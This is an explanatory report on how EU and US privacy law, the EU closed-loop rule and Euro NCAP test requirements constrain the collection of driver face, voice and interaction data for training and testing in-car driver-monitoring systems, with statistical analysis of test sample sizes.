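# Data-protection limits on collecting driver biometric and interaction data to train and test in-car AI

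## What cars record about drivers and what AI developers use it for

A driver monitoring system is a set of sensors and software that estimates whether the driver is attentive, drowsy or impaired. The main sensor is usually a small infrared camera aimed at the driver's face. The same car often has microphones for a voice assistant and a computer that logs which switches and screens the driver touches. Much of the software behind these functions is built with machine learning. To detect drowsiness, for example, developers train a program on many recordings of drowsy and alert people, and it learns to tell them apart. Privacy law limits what developers may collect and keep, often including the recordings of many different drivers that they need for safety testing.

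### Four kinds of driver data

Current safety rules have made video of the face and eyes the most important kind of driver data. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, describes infrared cameras that don't need visible light and so work at night. The software measures how far the eyelids are open in each image and which way the head and eyes are pointing. Long eyelid closures suggest drowsiness. A gaze that stays off the road suggests distraction, as does a series of short glances away, which is typical of phone use. One product in the review, the RVS-350, sounds an alarm when the eyes stay shut for more than two seconds, but waits four to seven seconds if the driver was talking or moving a lot just before. The software doesn't need the driver's name for any of this,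 but it takes its measurements from images of the face, which anyone who knows the driver would recognise.

Voice is similar. A microphone records sound, speech-recognition software turns it into words, and other software works out what the speaker wants. The car can lower the temperature without identifying the speaker, but to "call my sister" it needs to identify whose contact list to use. A carmaker may also want the car to tell voices apart so that it can load each person's settings. Researchers also try to infer tiredness and mood from speech. Whatever the purpose, the raw recording contains a recognisable voice, and it captures passengers as well as the driver.

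Physiological signals are the least mature of the four. A camera can detect a pulse from slight changes in skin colour, radar can detect breathing from chest movement, and electrodes in the rim of a steering wheel can register the heart's electrical activity through the hands. According to Deans and colleagues, body signals can in principle reveal the onset of drowsiness earlier than camera images do, but such sensing is still mostly confined to research. Few drivers would put up with electrodes on the head, and nobody yet knows how accurate the more tolerable sensors are in real driving. Identity matters a little more for these signals. A system can read a pulse without knowing who the driver is, but resting pulse varies between people, so the system may do better if it can recognise a returning driver and compare today's reading with earlier ones.

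Interaction data are records of what a driver says to, touches or asks of the car, and of how the car responds. With a voice assistant, they might include the request, the answer, and whether the driver then gave up and pressed the button. Carmakers were using such records for safety well before driver-facing cameras became common. Mercedes-Benz's Attention Assist, introduced in 2009, checks the driver's steering for signs of fatigue and combines them with more than 70 other parameters, including how often the driver uses the car's controls. It can do this without the driver's face or name, but the log can't safely be called anonymous, because a few months of destinations and phone calls will often point to one household. In a comparison that Deans and colleagues reproduce, systems that rely on steering and lane position are generally less accurate than cameras at detecting drowsiness, which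 is one reason developers are interested in recording the face.

### From the camera to the warning, or to a dataset

Suppose a driver at 60 km/h looks down at a phone in their lap. An infrared lamp lights the driver's face while a camera takes a stream of images. In each image, software locates the eyes and head and computes the line of sight. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) set requirements for the EU's compulsory advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW). They fix a standard eye point 635 mm above a reference point in the seat and divide the driver's surroundings into areas as seen from there. By default, looking at the windscreen or windows, or within 10 degrees of them, does not count as distraction. Looking at most of the area below a plane that slopes 30 degrees downward from the eye point, including the lap, does count.

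A timer now runs, and a flaw in the image or a brief upward flick of the eyes must not reset it. The manufacturer sets the tolerance for these interruptions, which must be at least 50 milliseconds. At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn the driver within 3.5 seconds, in which time a car at 60 km/h travels about 58 metres. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Difficult conditions that the manufacturer has declared in advance can add 1.5 seconds to either limit. The warning combines a light or message with a sound or vibration, and it may intensify until the driver looks up.

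By that point the images have served their purpose. The warning needed a direction and a duration, and the car can overwrite everything else. (The EU rule forbids the system to identify the driver and obliges it to work in a "closed loop", a requirement with large consequences for developers.)

A recording that a developer wants to keep must first leave the car, either over the mobile network or, in a test vehicle, on a disk that an engineer removes. Some commercial fleets already send footage out of their vehicles for another purpose. Guardian, a monitoring system that Seeing Machines sells to fleet operators, passes risky incidents to trained analysts, who review each one and notify the fleet manager if they confirm that the driver was fatigued. Deans and colleagues assume that these analysts see video from the driver-facing camera, and note the privacy implications.

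An annotator then labels the clip, marking where the driver is looking and when the eyelids close. Drowsiness is harder to label because no single frame shows it. Researchers commonly ask drivers to rate themselves on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which has nine steps from very alert to fighting sleep. The EU's drowsiness warning (DDAW) refers to the same scale, and *Pioneering In-Cabin Monitoring*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives level 7 as the point from which the car may warn the driver.

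Developers then split the labelled clips into two sets. They train the model on one set by adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the labels. They test the finished model on the other set by counting the real events it misses and the false alarms it raises.

The first route can run without anyone ever seeing the driver, but in the second a person usually has to look at the driver's face to label it. Developers also have to keep the clip for as long as they want to retrain the model or check an old result.

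### Why training data and test data are different needs

The volume of data matters a great deal in training. The fleet operators and suppliers whom Deans and colleagues interviewed said that camera systems had improved greatly in two or three years, partly because of far larger volumes of training data. Only eight people were interviewed, and some had products to sell, but the claim fits general experience with machine learning. Training data can also have gaps without ruining the result, because a model that has learned about eyelids from many faces may still work on a face unlike any of them.

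Developers have to test whether the model copes with gaps in its training data, and the test data cannot have the same gaps. The test clips must be new to the model, preferably from people who were absent from the training data, because otherwise a good score may only reflect memory. The clips must also include every group the developer makes a claim about. The makers of the RVS-350 state that it does not work for people with only one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows. If a different system were tested on 1,000 drivers and failed only for the ten who had one eye, it would still score 99 per cent.

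Reporting the ten separately would expose that failure, but ten successes would be weak evidence that the system works for the group as a whole. If a system fails for a share *p* of the drivers in a group, the chance that it works for all *n* of those in the test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *n* = 10 and *p* = 0.26, that chance is about 5 per cent, so a perfect result with ten people is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with failure for one driver in four. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 per cent at the same level of confidence takes about 300 drivers from the group, with no failures.

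Before a vehicle model goes on sale in the EU, authorities check that it meets the rules, a process called type approval. Their spot check of the distraction warning needs only one test driver, who looks in turn at places such as the knees, the air vents and the gear shifter. Unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise, this driver has no glasses, hat, mask or beard. The authorities rely on a dossier from the manufacturer for evidence that the warning works for other drivers. In it, the manufacturer must report repeated tests with human drivers, give the number and demographics of those drivers, and show that the system is effective for "a representative part of the driving population in the Union". The rule sets no minimum number of participants.

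### The legal terms

Most of the terms come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Personal data* means any information about an identified or identifiable living person, so the clip of the driver with the phone is personal data even if no name is attached. The *controller* is whoever decides why and how to process the data. That could be the carmaker, the supplier of the camera software or the haulage firm that owns the lorry, and sometimes two of them share the role. A labelling company that only follows the controller's instructions has fewer duties.

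A controller needs a legal ground to process personal data. The best known is *consent*, which is valid only if people give it freely, for a specific purpose and with proper information, and can withdraw it later. A van driver whose employer has installed the camera cannot easily refuse, so that driver's consent is doubtful.

Two further principles apply whichever ground the controller chooses. *Purpose limitation* bars a controller from collecting data for one purpose and then using them for an incompatible one. Lawyers can disagree about whether "warn this driver" and "improve the product" are compatible. *Data minimisation* means processing no more personal data than the purpose needs. Warning the driver requires very little, while a training set may well require images of the whole face. Each member state has a *data-protection authority*, an independent public body that supervises controllers,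 hears complaints, carries out investigations and can fine controllers or order them to stop.

The GDPR and the EU's AI Act are general rules that were not written for car cabins. *From Review to Design* (Khana, Shariff and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they offer important guidance but are not specific enough for in-cabin sensing.

### The mandates in Europe and the United States

The distraction warning became compulsory for new vehicle types in the EU on 7 July 2024 and for all new cars, vans, lorries and buses on 7 July 2026, under the timetable in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 13.7.2023* (2023). The drowsiness warning, which can work from steering alone, became compulsory for all new vehicles in July 2024. The distraction rule does not require a camera, but a car would probably need one to follow a driver's gaze. The European Commission estimates that distraction causes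 between 10 and 30 per cent of crashes in Europe.

It also plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027, covering intermittent distraction and non-visual distraction, such as a wandering mind. Developers will need new recordings and labels for these, since a driver lost in thought may still be looking at the road. In March 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation modelled on the EU's, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks such rules.

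American law requires more, but the regulator has yet to issue the rule that would put it into effect. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 requires a safety standard under which new passenger cars must detect an impaired driver and then prevent or limit driving. The car may monitor the driver's performance, measure blood alcohol or do both, but it must do so passively, without the driver having to blow into anything. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, missed the 15 November 2024 deadline for the final rule, having published only an advance notice that asked for information. NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), gives no date for a rule and lists privacy among the issues the agency has yet to settle.

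In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to cut off funding for the mandated rule (Hoodline, 2026). Proposals to repeal the mandate outright followed in the spring, including *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri* (Burlison, 2026). On 24 October 2026 *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), an opinion column sceptical of the technology, reported that NHTSA had neither issued nor formally proposed regulations.

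The agency's main objection is accuracy. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warns that even a system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time could make millions to tens of millions of errors annually. That estimate looks low, if anything, since one error in every thousand trips would come to 227 million.

The choice of sensor affects whom developers must record to prove its accuracy. NHTSA has built a prototype device that simulates the breath of an alcohol-impaired person, so testing a breath sensor doesn't require an impaired person. It has nothing comparable for cameras that infer drunkenness from the eyes and face, and writes that these would require additional test tools and protocols. Until those exist, anyone testing such a camera will probably have to film people who have been drinking.

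## The case for keeping driver data inside the car

Data-protection authorities and privacy groups point out that a distraction warning does not need the picture of the driver's face once the car has worked out where the driver is looking, so keeping the picture adds an unnecessary risk for that purpose. If the picture never leaves the car, nobody can steal it from a company's server, sell it to an insurer or demand it from the carmaker with a court order. A carmaker's future managers can change any promise it has made to protect recordings.

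Some production cars have worked this way for years. One is General Motors' Super Cruise, which steers and accelerates automatically while an infrared camera checks that the driver is watching the road. Charles Green, a retired engineer who helped create it, described the first versions in Consumer Reports' *How Driver Monitoring Systems Can Protect Drivers and Their Privacy*, an article written soon after the 2021 infrastructure law. The camera had no facial recognition or video capability, and it told the rest of the car only whether the driver was looking at the road. To Green's knowledge, nobody could get images of the driver out of the car. BMW, Ford, General Motors and Subaru all told the magazine that their monitoring systems sent no data or video beyond the vehicle. These are the companies' own assurances, but they do suggest that a carmaker can sell a working system without exporting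 anything. (Tesla's cars could already send cabin video to the company if the owner agreed.)

### The European Data Protection Board's guidelines

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, set out the argument in detail in its *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021). The guidelines are not binding law, but these authorities enforce the GDPR, so a carmaker takes a risk by ignoring the guidelines.

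The Board's main recommendation is to process personal data inside the vehicle wherever possible. The driver then keeps sole control of the data, attackers have fewer ways in, and the car doesn't have to wait for a distant server, which matters when a warning is due within seconds. However, the Board points out that outsiders can attack the car's own computers and that data can leak when someone sells parts of the vehicle. When some information has to leave the car, the Board suggests "hybrid processing". For example, an insurer that rewards careful driving could receive a monthly score without the braking record used to calculate it.

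The Board bases its consent rules on classifying a connected car as "terminal equipment", the same legal category as a phone or a computer. Under the ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law on electronic communications, anyone who wants to read information stored in such equipment generally needs the user's consent first. Exceptions cover transmitting a communication and providing an online service the user has requested, such as navigation. Collecting clips to improve an eye tracker doesn't fit easily under either exception. The company must ask for consent separately from the contract to buy or lease the car, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

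The Board also says that a company that has taken data from the car under the ePrivacy rule may not reuse it simply by judging the new purpose compatible with the old one, as the GDPR otherwise allows. The company must get new consent or point to a law that permits the new use. On this view, a driver's consent to remote diagnostics does not cover using the data to train a drowsiness detector.

Even so, the Board doubts that consent works well in cars. Passengers, and people who rent a car, borrow it or buy it second-hand, may never have seen the original request. This is a good argument for local processing, because a carmaker that sends no data out of the car doesn't need their permission.

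The Board gives stricter advice for cars that recognise the driver by face, voice or fingerprint. It wants drivers to have a non-biometric alternative, such as a key or a code, that is no harder to use. The car should encrypt the template, which is the set of stored measurements it compares with the next face or voice, and keep it on board. It should process the raw images or sound in real time and never store them, even locally. A distraction camera does not need to identify the driver, so the limits on storing its images come mainly from other sources.

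The Board also regards it as forbidden, with a few exceptions such as accident studies, to process data outside the car if they reveal a criminal offence or traffic violation. Its examples are a car crossing a white line and a car's speed combined with its exact location. A clip of a driver holding a phone would seem to fall under the same restriction wherever phone use at the wheel is illegal. Such clips are among those developers most need, so the restriction could affect distraction research more than the Board may have intended.

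In June 2026 the Board condensed its advice into a short summary, *Connected vehicles & mobility data* (2026). The Board says designers should ask whether they need to send data to the cloud or whether the car can calculate the result itself. The summary states more directly than the guidelines did that a customer who refuses data collection must still be able to buy and drive the car. The advice on biometric templates and raw authentication data is unchanged.

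In 2021 the Board acknowledged that functions based on machine learning may require large amounts of data collected over a long period. But it discussed this need under the heading of excessive data collection, as a risk to control, and did not weigh it as a safety interest.

### The closed-loop rule, clause by clause

EU lawmakers went further on drowsiness and distraction warnings than the Board later did. Article 6(3) of *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* makes privacy a condition of type approval.

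The first clause forbids the two systems to "continuously record nor retain any data other than what is necessary" for their purposes within the closed loop. The systems can still keep some data, since a drowsiness warning that looks for a change in steering has to store the earlier steering, and a distraction warning has to track how long the driver has been looking away. The clause rules out keeping data for any other purpose, which on the natural reading includes improving next year's software. The word "continuously" seems a weak basis for keeping even an occasional clip of a few seconds, since the clip would still be retained data that the warning doesn't need. Blurring the face wouldn't clearly help either, because the clause covers "any data" and not only personal data.

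The second clause bars third parties from accessing the data at any time. The article does not define "third party". In the GDPR, the term excludes the controller and the companies that work on its instructions, so a carmaker could argue that it is not a third party to its own system.

That argument does little to help the carmaker, because the third clause requires the system to delete the data immediately after processing. Lawyers could debate whether processing ends with each image or each warning, but it clearly ends long before an engineer could label the clip. The article's final rule is that the two systems must not confuse the driver with separate, simultaneous prompts for the same action.

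Suppose light reflecting off one driver's glasses causes the software to register her as looking at the door whenever she checks her left mirror. The alarm keeps sounding, so she switches it off at the start of every trip, since the system has to turn itself back on each time. The manufacturer receives no image and no record of where the software estimated she was looking. On a strict reading, it may not even receive a count of the alarms. If she complains to a dealer, an engineer may be able to reproduce the fault, but will first have to guess whether the cause is her glasses, her height or the position of her seat.

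If the system misses a driver reading a message for six seconds, it has no sign that anything went wrong, and the driver is unlikely to report it. Manufacturers will therefore hear about false alarms from annoyed customers but almost nothing about misses. Complaints alone would push them towards making the systems less sensitive, whether or not that was safer. The complaints have already begun. Christoph Dernbach of the news agency dpa, in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitaler Aufpasser* (2026), describes cars that beep incessantly after the driver looks briefly at the landscape or at the children in the back.

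Article 6(4) of the regulation treats crash data differently. It requires an event data recorder that stores the car's speed, braking, position on the road and the state of its safety systems just before, during and just after a collision. This recorder must also work as a closed loop, and its data must be anonymous, but national authorities may obtain the data for accident research, including research for type approval. To protect the owner, the recorder may not store anything that identifies the individual car, including the last four digits of its identification number.

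So lawmakers knew how to let researchers learn from cars on the road without identifying the owners, but they provided no such route for the two driver warnings. They may have had a good reason, since a face is much harder to anonymise than a speed reading, but that reason doesn't apply to a count of alarms. The crash recorder helps little, because it might show that the distraction warning was active before a collision, but not whether the driver was looking at the road.

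The closed-loop rule covers only the two warnings, and whether another function may use the same camera is a separate question.

### What the German authorities approved

German social media users sharply criticised the cameras in July 2026 under the slogan "Big Brother rides along". A spokesperson for the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI) then told dpa that the office was satisfied that the data may not go to third parties and that the system must delete them straight after processing. "To that extent", the spokesperson said, the legislation meets data-protection requirements. Knauth (2026), writing in *Automobilindustrie* from dpa's material, summarised this as no general breach of data protection.

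The approval depends on those two conditions, so it would not cover a car that sent its images elsewhere or kept them. The spokesperson explained who could act on violations but did not list particular ones. The data-protection authorities of the German states can check whether carmakers comply, and can use coercive measures in serious cases. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can spot-check vehicle types and start recalls.

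The spokesperson was judging the wording of a law and did not report that anyone had inspected a car's software to confirm that it deletes the images. The federal office (BfDI) would not normally do this itself. It explained in an earlier letter about Tesla that state authorities supervise private companies according to where the company has its seat, which for Tesla in Germany meant the Bavarian authority. Drivers who want to know whether their own car complies with the rule will have to wait for a state authority or the transport authority to check.

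### The American privacy groups

Privacy groups in the United States are debating what NHTSA's pending rule on impaired driving should include. In *Vehicle Safety Systems*, a report setting out proposals from the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, Washington (2024) argues that privacy risks are often lowest when only the vehicle processes personal information and the manufacturer never sees it. The report recommends storing data on the vehicle where possible, limiting how long anyone keeps them, and barring companies from sharing personal impairment data or using them for other purposes.

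Much of Washington's argument concerns data collected for one purpose being used for another. A reading that suggests a driver is drunk is health information, and an insurer or the police might want it for reasons other than the safety system's use. Removing the driver's name gives limited protection, because the vehicle identification number can be traced to the owner. If the car reports on whoever is driving, an abusive partner who owns it can use the reports to monitor the driver.

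*On the Road to Risk* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaigning group in Washington, DC, describes connected-car privacy as a problem for nearly every driver and a greater one for targets of domestic violence. It finds major gaps in protection despite recent state laws. It covers connected cars in general, including the location and driving records they already transmit. A log of who was driving and in what condition would add to what an abuser could learn from those records.

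Chelsey Colbert, formerly of the Future of Privacy Forum, told Consumer Reports that eye-tracking data can be enough to infer a person's gender, age, body weight or emotional state. If so, exporting gaze measurements instead of video would remove only part of the risk. Colbert wants systems to collect and share only the minimum they need to function. Carmakers also have a conflict of interest in holding cabin footage. Kelly Funkhouser, the magazine's manager for vehicle technology, raised the possibility that a carmaker could use it after a crash to blame the driver and deflect attention from its own automation.

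Drivers share some of these worries. In 2023, the Future of Privacy Forum and the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety, a carmakers' group, surveyed people over 21. When asked about vehicle safety systems, 39 per cent called a ban on sharing data with third parties a "must have", 34 per cent wanted data to stay on the car and 33 per cent wanted instant deletion. But more of them worried about inaccuracy (about 60 per cent) than about privacy (just under half).

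The privacy groups also want accuracy. Washington calls for bias testing and for systems that do not raise false alarms more often for people from marginalised communities. Nandita Sampath, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, wants monitoring to work consistently across skin colours and when drivers wear sunglasses, hats or face masks. Sampath also argues that anyone a car wrongly judges to be impaired must be able to contest the decision. These demands are reasonable but hard to reconcile with immediate deletion. A driver contesting a decision will have little evidence if the car has already erased the data.

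### Learning from failures without customers' recordings

Developers' best reply is that a system is hard to correct if it cannot record its failures, because engineers usually fix software by studying the cases it got wrong. Michael Praxenthaler, a traffic psychologist at the insurer Allianz's technology centre, told dpa that field studies show the warnings have a good effect on where drivers look, but that there is still no proof that they lower crash risk in real traffic. Crash statistics may eventually supply that proof, but they are unlikely to show which drivers the system fails to read.

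Privacy advocates can answer that dedicated studies of volunteers will supply the recordings. A volunteer knows about the cameras, agrees to a stated use and can withdraw, none of which is true of a passenger in a borrowed car. European regulators have left room for this kind of research. Zanfir-Fortuna and Colbert, in *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Connected Cars Focus on Data Protection by Design* (2020), read the Board's exception for accident studies as covering those to which the owner or driver has consented. The type-approval dossier already relies on tests with human drivers. Consumer Reports also tested the systems then available without using customers' recordings, and found that they reliably detected distraction in different drivers at night and in drivers wearing masks or sunglasses.

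A volunteer study is the better method for finding misses, the moments when a driver's eyes leave the road and the car gives no warning. Researchers can mount a second camera that records the whole drive, then search the footage for these moments. If customers' cars saved a clip only when the alarm sounded, the collection would contain false alarms and correct warnings but no misses.

Volunteer studies are much weaker on rare faults. If a fault appears on average once in 10,000 hours of driving, a study of 100 volunteers who each drive for 100 hours should catch it about once, with a 37 per cent chance of missing it entirely. A million customers who each drive five hours a week would run into the same fault about 500 times a week. The people who volunteer may also differ from those who don't, and a study of any size could miss a fault that affects only the second group.

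Counting alarms would help here with little loss of privacy. If cars reported only how often each model's warning sounded, an engineer could see that the number had doubled after a software update and recruit volunteers to find out why. The Board's hybrid processing seems to allow such a report if the driver consents. The closed-loop rule, read strictly, does not allow it, but lawmakers could use the exception they wrote for the crash recorder as a starting point for changing that.

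## The case for recording many different drivers

Safety bodies and developers base their case for recording many different drivers on the people whose faces the software misreads. If the software can't follow a driver's eyes, it won't warn that driver when they are distracted. Engineers can tell from a count of alarms that a system has gone wrong, but not whose face it misread, and drivers are unlikely to report a missing warning. To find the failure, someone has to record people with faces like that driver's in a car, work out from the recording where they were looking, and compare that with what the software reported.

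Failing to read a driver's gaze may affect a car's braking as well as its warnings. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) publishes star ratings that carmakers compete for. Its *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) awards points to cars whose emergency braking or lane support reacts more readily when the driver is looking away. If the camera can't read a driver's gaze, the car brakes as late as it would for someone watching the road. This also puts pedestrians at risk, and they have no say in what the car records.

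Palao, Fredriksson and Lenné explain in *Euro NCAP's Current and Future In-Cabin Monitoring Systems Assessment* that Euro NCAP wants systems to work whatever the driver's facial hair, skin type or stature, so that drivers are protected as much of the time as possible. Palao works for Euro NCAP and Lenné for Seeing Machines, which sells these systems, so both have a stake in the technology, although the reasoning doesn't depend on who gives it.

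### Why the software needs to meet different faces

Euro NCAP measures the gap between a driver's upper and lower eyelids when the driver is awake and attentive, and wants systems to cope with gaps from 6 to 12 mm. When a driver with a 12 mm gap becomes sleepy and the eyes half close, the gap is 6 mm, the same as that of a wide-awake driver at the other end of the range. A program with a single fixed threshold would either miss the first driver's drowsiness or repeatedly flag the second driver as drowsy.

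Developers can program the car to measure each driver's normal eyelid gap at the start of a trip. But some people are already tired when they set off, so the car may use the wrong baseline. To find out how often this happens, developers need recordings of people with narrow and wide eyes, both when alert and when sleepy.

Actors can't easily stand in for drowsy drivers. According to Palao and colleagues, drowsiness has no single repeatable pattern across individuals, and developers should use drivers who are actually drowsy. Deans and colleagues cite accuracy figures of 72 to 99.6 per cent for detecting drowsiness from images, but warn that these come mostly from laboratories and that many of the datasets used artificial behaviour, such as people pretending to yawn. Nobody knows how well those figures apply to real roads.

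### What Euro NCAP asks a system to cope with

Version 1.2 of Euro NCAP's protocol, from July 2026, gives driver monitoring 25 of the 30 points for driver engagement. To earn any of them, a system has to cover the full range of every listed "noise variable", Euro NCAP's term for anything about the driver, the lighting or the driver's behaviour that could interfere with monitoring.

The system must work for drivers of both sexes, from age 16–18 to 80. Heights run from the 5th percentile for women (shorter than about 95 per cent of women) to the 95th percentile for men. Skin tones cover all six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to grade skin from very pale to very dark. The eyelid range is the 6 to 12 mm already mentioned.

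The system must also work in light ranging from near-darkness (1 lux) to full sunlight (100,000 lux). It must handle glasses that let through more than 70 per cent of the light, even with thick rims, as well as beards shorter than 20 mm or longer than 150 mm, face masks, and a driver who is talking.

Euro NCAP is more lenient about dark sunglasses, hats, a fringe over the eyes, thick eyelash make-up and a hand at the top of the steering wheel. The system is allowed to stop working in these cases, but it must notify the driver within ten seconds. Sunglasses count as dark if they pass less than 15 per cent of the light at the camera's wavelength, which is usually infrared, so a pair that looks almost black to a person may be clear to the camera. For eating, laughing, singing, smoking, sneezing and rubbing the eyes, the manufacturer only has to describe the effect on the system.

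No other regulation or protocol that Deans and colleagues reviewed is as specific about the diversity of drivers. But the list leaves out drivers with one eye or with scars around the eyebrows, two of the groups for whom the makers of the RVS-350 say their product does not work. A car could therefore earn every available point without protecting those drivers.

### How many people it takes to show that a system works

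The manufacturer has to show that it covers these ranges by submitting a dossier at least two months before testing. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (SD 201, version 1.1, October 2025) suggests the participant counts below for the distraction tests.

| Group | People suggested | Failure rate still possible if nobody fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest 5 per cent; tallest 5 per cent | 1 each | 95 per cent |
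| Everyone in between | 8 | 31 per cent |
| Men; women | 3 each | 63 per cent |
| Aged 18–30; aged 31–55 | 3 each | 63 per cent |
| Over 55 | 2 | 78 per cent |
| Skin types 1–2; 3–4; 5–6 | 2 each | 78 per cent |
| Eyelid gap 6–8 mm; 8–10 mm; over 10 mm | 1 each | 95 per cent |

I calculated the right-hand column using the method from the first section, treating each person as one independent trial; it is not part of Euro NCAP's guidance. If the system works for all *n* people, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 78 per cent for two people. So a system could fail for three-quarters of drivers with very dark skin and still have a realistic chance of a perfect score on the two tested.

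To bring the limit down to 5 per cent, a test needs 59 people from the group and no failures. Smaller samples still catch gross faults. A test with two people is certain to expose a system that fails for everyone in their group, and has a 75 per cent chance of exposing one that fails for half the group. If the system fails for one person in ten, the chance is only 19 per cent.

The suggested counts add up to ten people by stature but only six by sex, so they are presumably minimums and not a description of one group of participants. Euro NCAP also suggests excluding participants under 18, although the protocol's age range starts at 16–18.

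For glasses, beards, masks and other obstructions, the guidance suggests 43 test cases per condition rather than a number of people, so all 43 clips with a long beard could come from one man. Those clips would show how reliably the system works for him, but would be much weaker evidence of how well it works for other men with beards.

Statisticians have a standard correction for repeated clips of the same person. If *k* people each supply *m* clips, the clips are equivalent to about *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. If two people supply 43 clips each, the 86 clips are equivalent to about four independent clips when ρ is 0.5 and about 17 when it is 0.1. The value of ρ for driver monitoring will depend on the fault, but a fault caused by the shape of someone's eyes will tend to recur in every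 clip of that person.

Comparing two groups takes even more people. If a system detects distraction 80 per cent of the time in one group and 60 per cent in another, a study needs about 82 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference. This again assumes one independent trial per person, and a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. With only two people per group, there is a 54 per cent chance that the system would do at least as well in the second group as in the first.

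Even when the right people take part, an average can hide a system's failure on one driver. The guidance suggests a true-positive rate (the share of real events that the system detects) of 80 per cent for most long distractions, averaged across participants and the places they look. A system that detected 90 per cent of the events for nine people and none for the tenth would average 81 per cent.

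One person can count towards several groups, which reduces the number of people a study needs. A study of 177 carefully chosen people could include 59 from each of the three skin bands and also 59 from each of the three eyelid bands. Testing combinations of these traits requires far more people. Three skin bands, three eyelid bands, three adult age bands and two sexes make 54 combinations, and 59 people in each would come to 3,186. Developers probably don't need to test every combination that thoroughly, but they can't rule out a fault that appears only when, say, narrow eyes and old age occur together.

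### False alarms need hours of driving

To measure detection rates, participants follow a script and look at the glovebox or a phone when asked. To measure false alarms, Euro NCAP asks for ordinary, unscripted driving. It suggests 1,800 to 6,000 minutes by day and the same at night, or 60 to 200 hours in all. One person per category is enough, so three well-chosen drivers could fill every category of stature, sex, age, skin and eyelids.

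The guidance also suggests a maximum rate of false alarms for each driver state. If false alarms happen independently at a steady average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than λ therefore takes about 3/λ hours without a false alarm.

| Driver state | Suggested maximum, false alarms per hour | Hours without a false alarm to confirm it |
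|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness or other impairment | 0.5 | 6 |
| Long distraction, short distraction or phone use (each) | 0.05 | 60 |
| Microsleep (eyes shut for 1–2 seconds) | 0.01 | 300 |
| Sleep | 0.005 | 600 |
| Unresponsive driver | 0.001 | 3,000 |

The suggested driving time is just long enough for distraction, provided the system raises no false alarms. It is too short for microsleep and sleep, and 15 to 50 times too short for an unresponsive driver. A system that raised ten false alarms per 1,000 hours instead of one would still have a 55 per cent chance of raising none in 60 hours.

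This last category probably matters most, because a car that classifies its driver as unresponsive may then slow down and stop by itself. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) describes a distinct warning before that happens, so an alert driver should have time to react. Even so, at a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 hours, someone who drives an hour a day would get one roughly every three years.

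Euro NCAP expects someone to review each alarm from the unscripted drives and decide whether it was false. The reviewer will usually need to see the driver, so a count of alarms alone would not be enough.

The guidance seems to put more weight on avoiding false alarms than on detecting every event, since it suggests detecting only 40 per cent of drowsy drivers. Deans and colleagues suspect that this is out of concern that annoyed drivers will switch the system off, which would cut detection to zero. If so, false alarms also need checking group by group. If a system detects distraction equally well in everyone but gives false alarms to people with narrow eyes far more often, those people will switch it off more often and end up with less protection.

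### What the law requires as a minimum

For EU type approval, as the first section explained, authorities need only one test driver to spot-check the distraction warning, who by default has no glasses, hat, mask or beard. The European Commission's *Rozporządzenie delegowane Komisji (UE) 2023/2590* (2023), the Polish version of the final text published in November 2023, keeps this minimum.

For that one driver, the check is quite thorough. The driver looks at up to 14 places in the cabin, each at two speeds, for a total of up to 28 measurements. The system fails if it misses the same measurement three times in a row. If every attempt were independent, a system that detected 80 per cent of these glances would pass the whole check about 80 per cent of the time, and one that detected 60 per cent would pass about 16 per cent of the time. Passing is therefore fairly good evidence that the warning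 works for the test driver, but almost none that it works for anyone else.

Evidence about other drivers has to come from the manufacturer's dossier. The European Commission requires proof that the system works for a representative group, but only "within its limitation ranges". The manufacturer itself describes these limitations, which may include characteristics of the driver. The manufacturer must also state which people it excluded from its tests and explain how the system can be tuned in a car adapted for a driver with special needs.

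An authority could refuse to accept a long list of exclusions as representative, but the rule sets no numerical threshold. The manufacturer may also disclose typical limitations in written information instead of having the car alert drivers when it can't read their faces, so a driver could own the car for years without finding out.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires drowsiness warning systems to be tested with at least ten participants, none of whom may have helped to develop the system. The test must record at least one correct or missed warning for each participant. Participants should match the vehicle's intended drivers, but the regulation explains this only with the example of holding a valid licence.

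The manufacturer can then choose between two pass marks. The first requires an average sensitivity (the share of drowsy episodes that the system detects) above 40 per cent, or above 35 per cent if the tests take place on an open road. A system that always detected drowsiness in five participants and never in the other five would average 50 per cent and pass.

The second pass mark requires the lower bound of a 90 per cent confidence interval to exceed 20 per cent. The European Commission prefers this one because it is meant to ensure that the warning works equally well for all drivers, but manufacturers don't have to use it. Twenty per cent is a low threshold, and ten people are too few to establish it separately for men and women, let alone for six skin types. Neither pass mark limits false alarms, although under another provision of the regulation the design should minimise errors.

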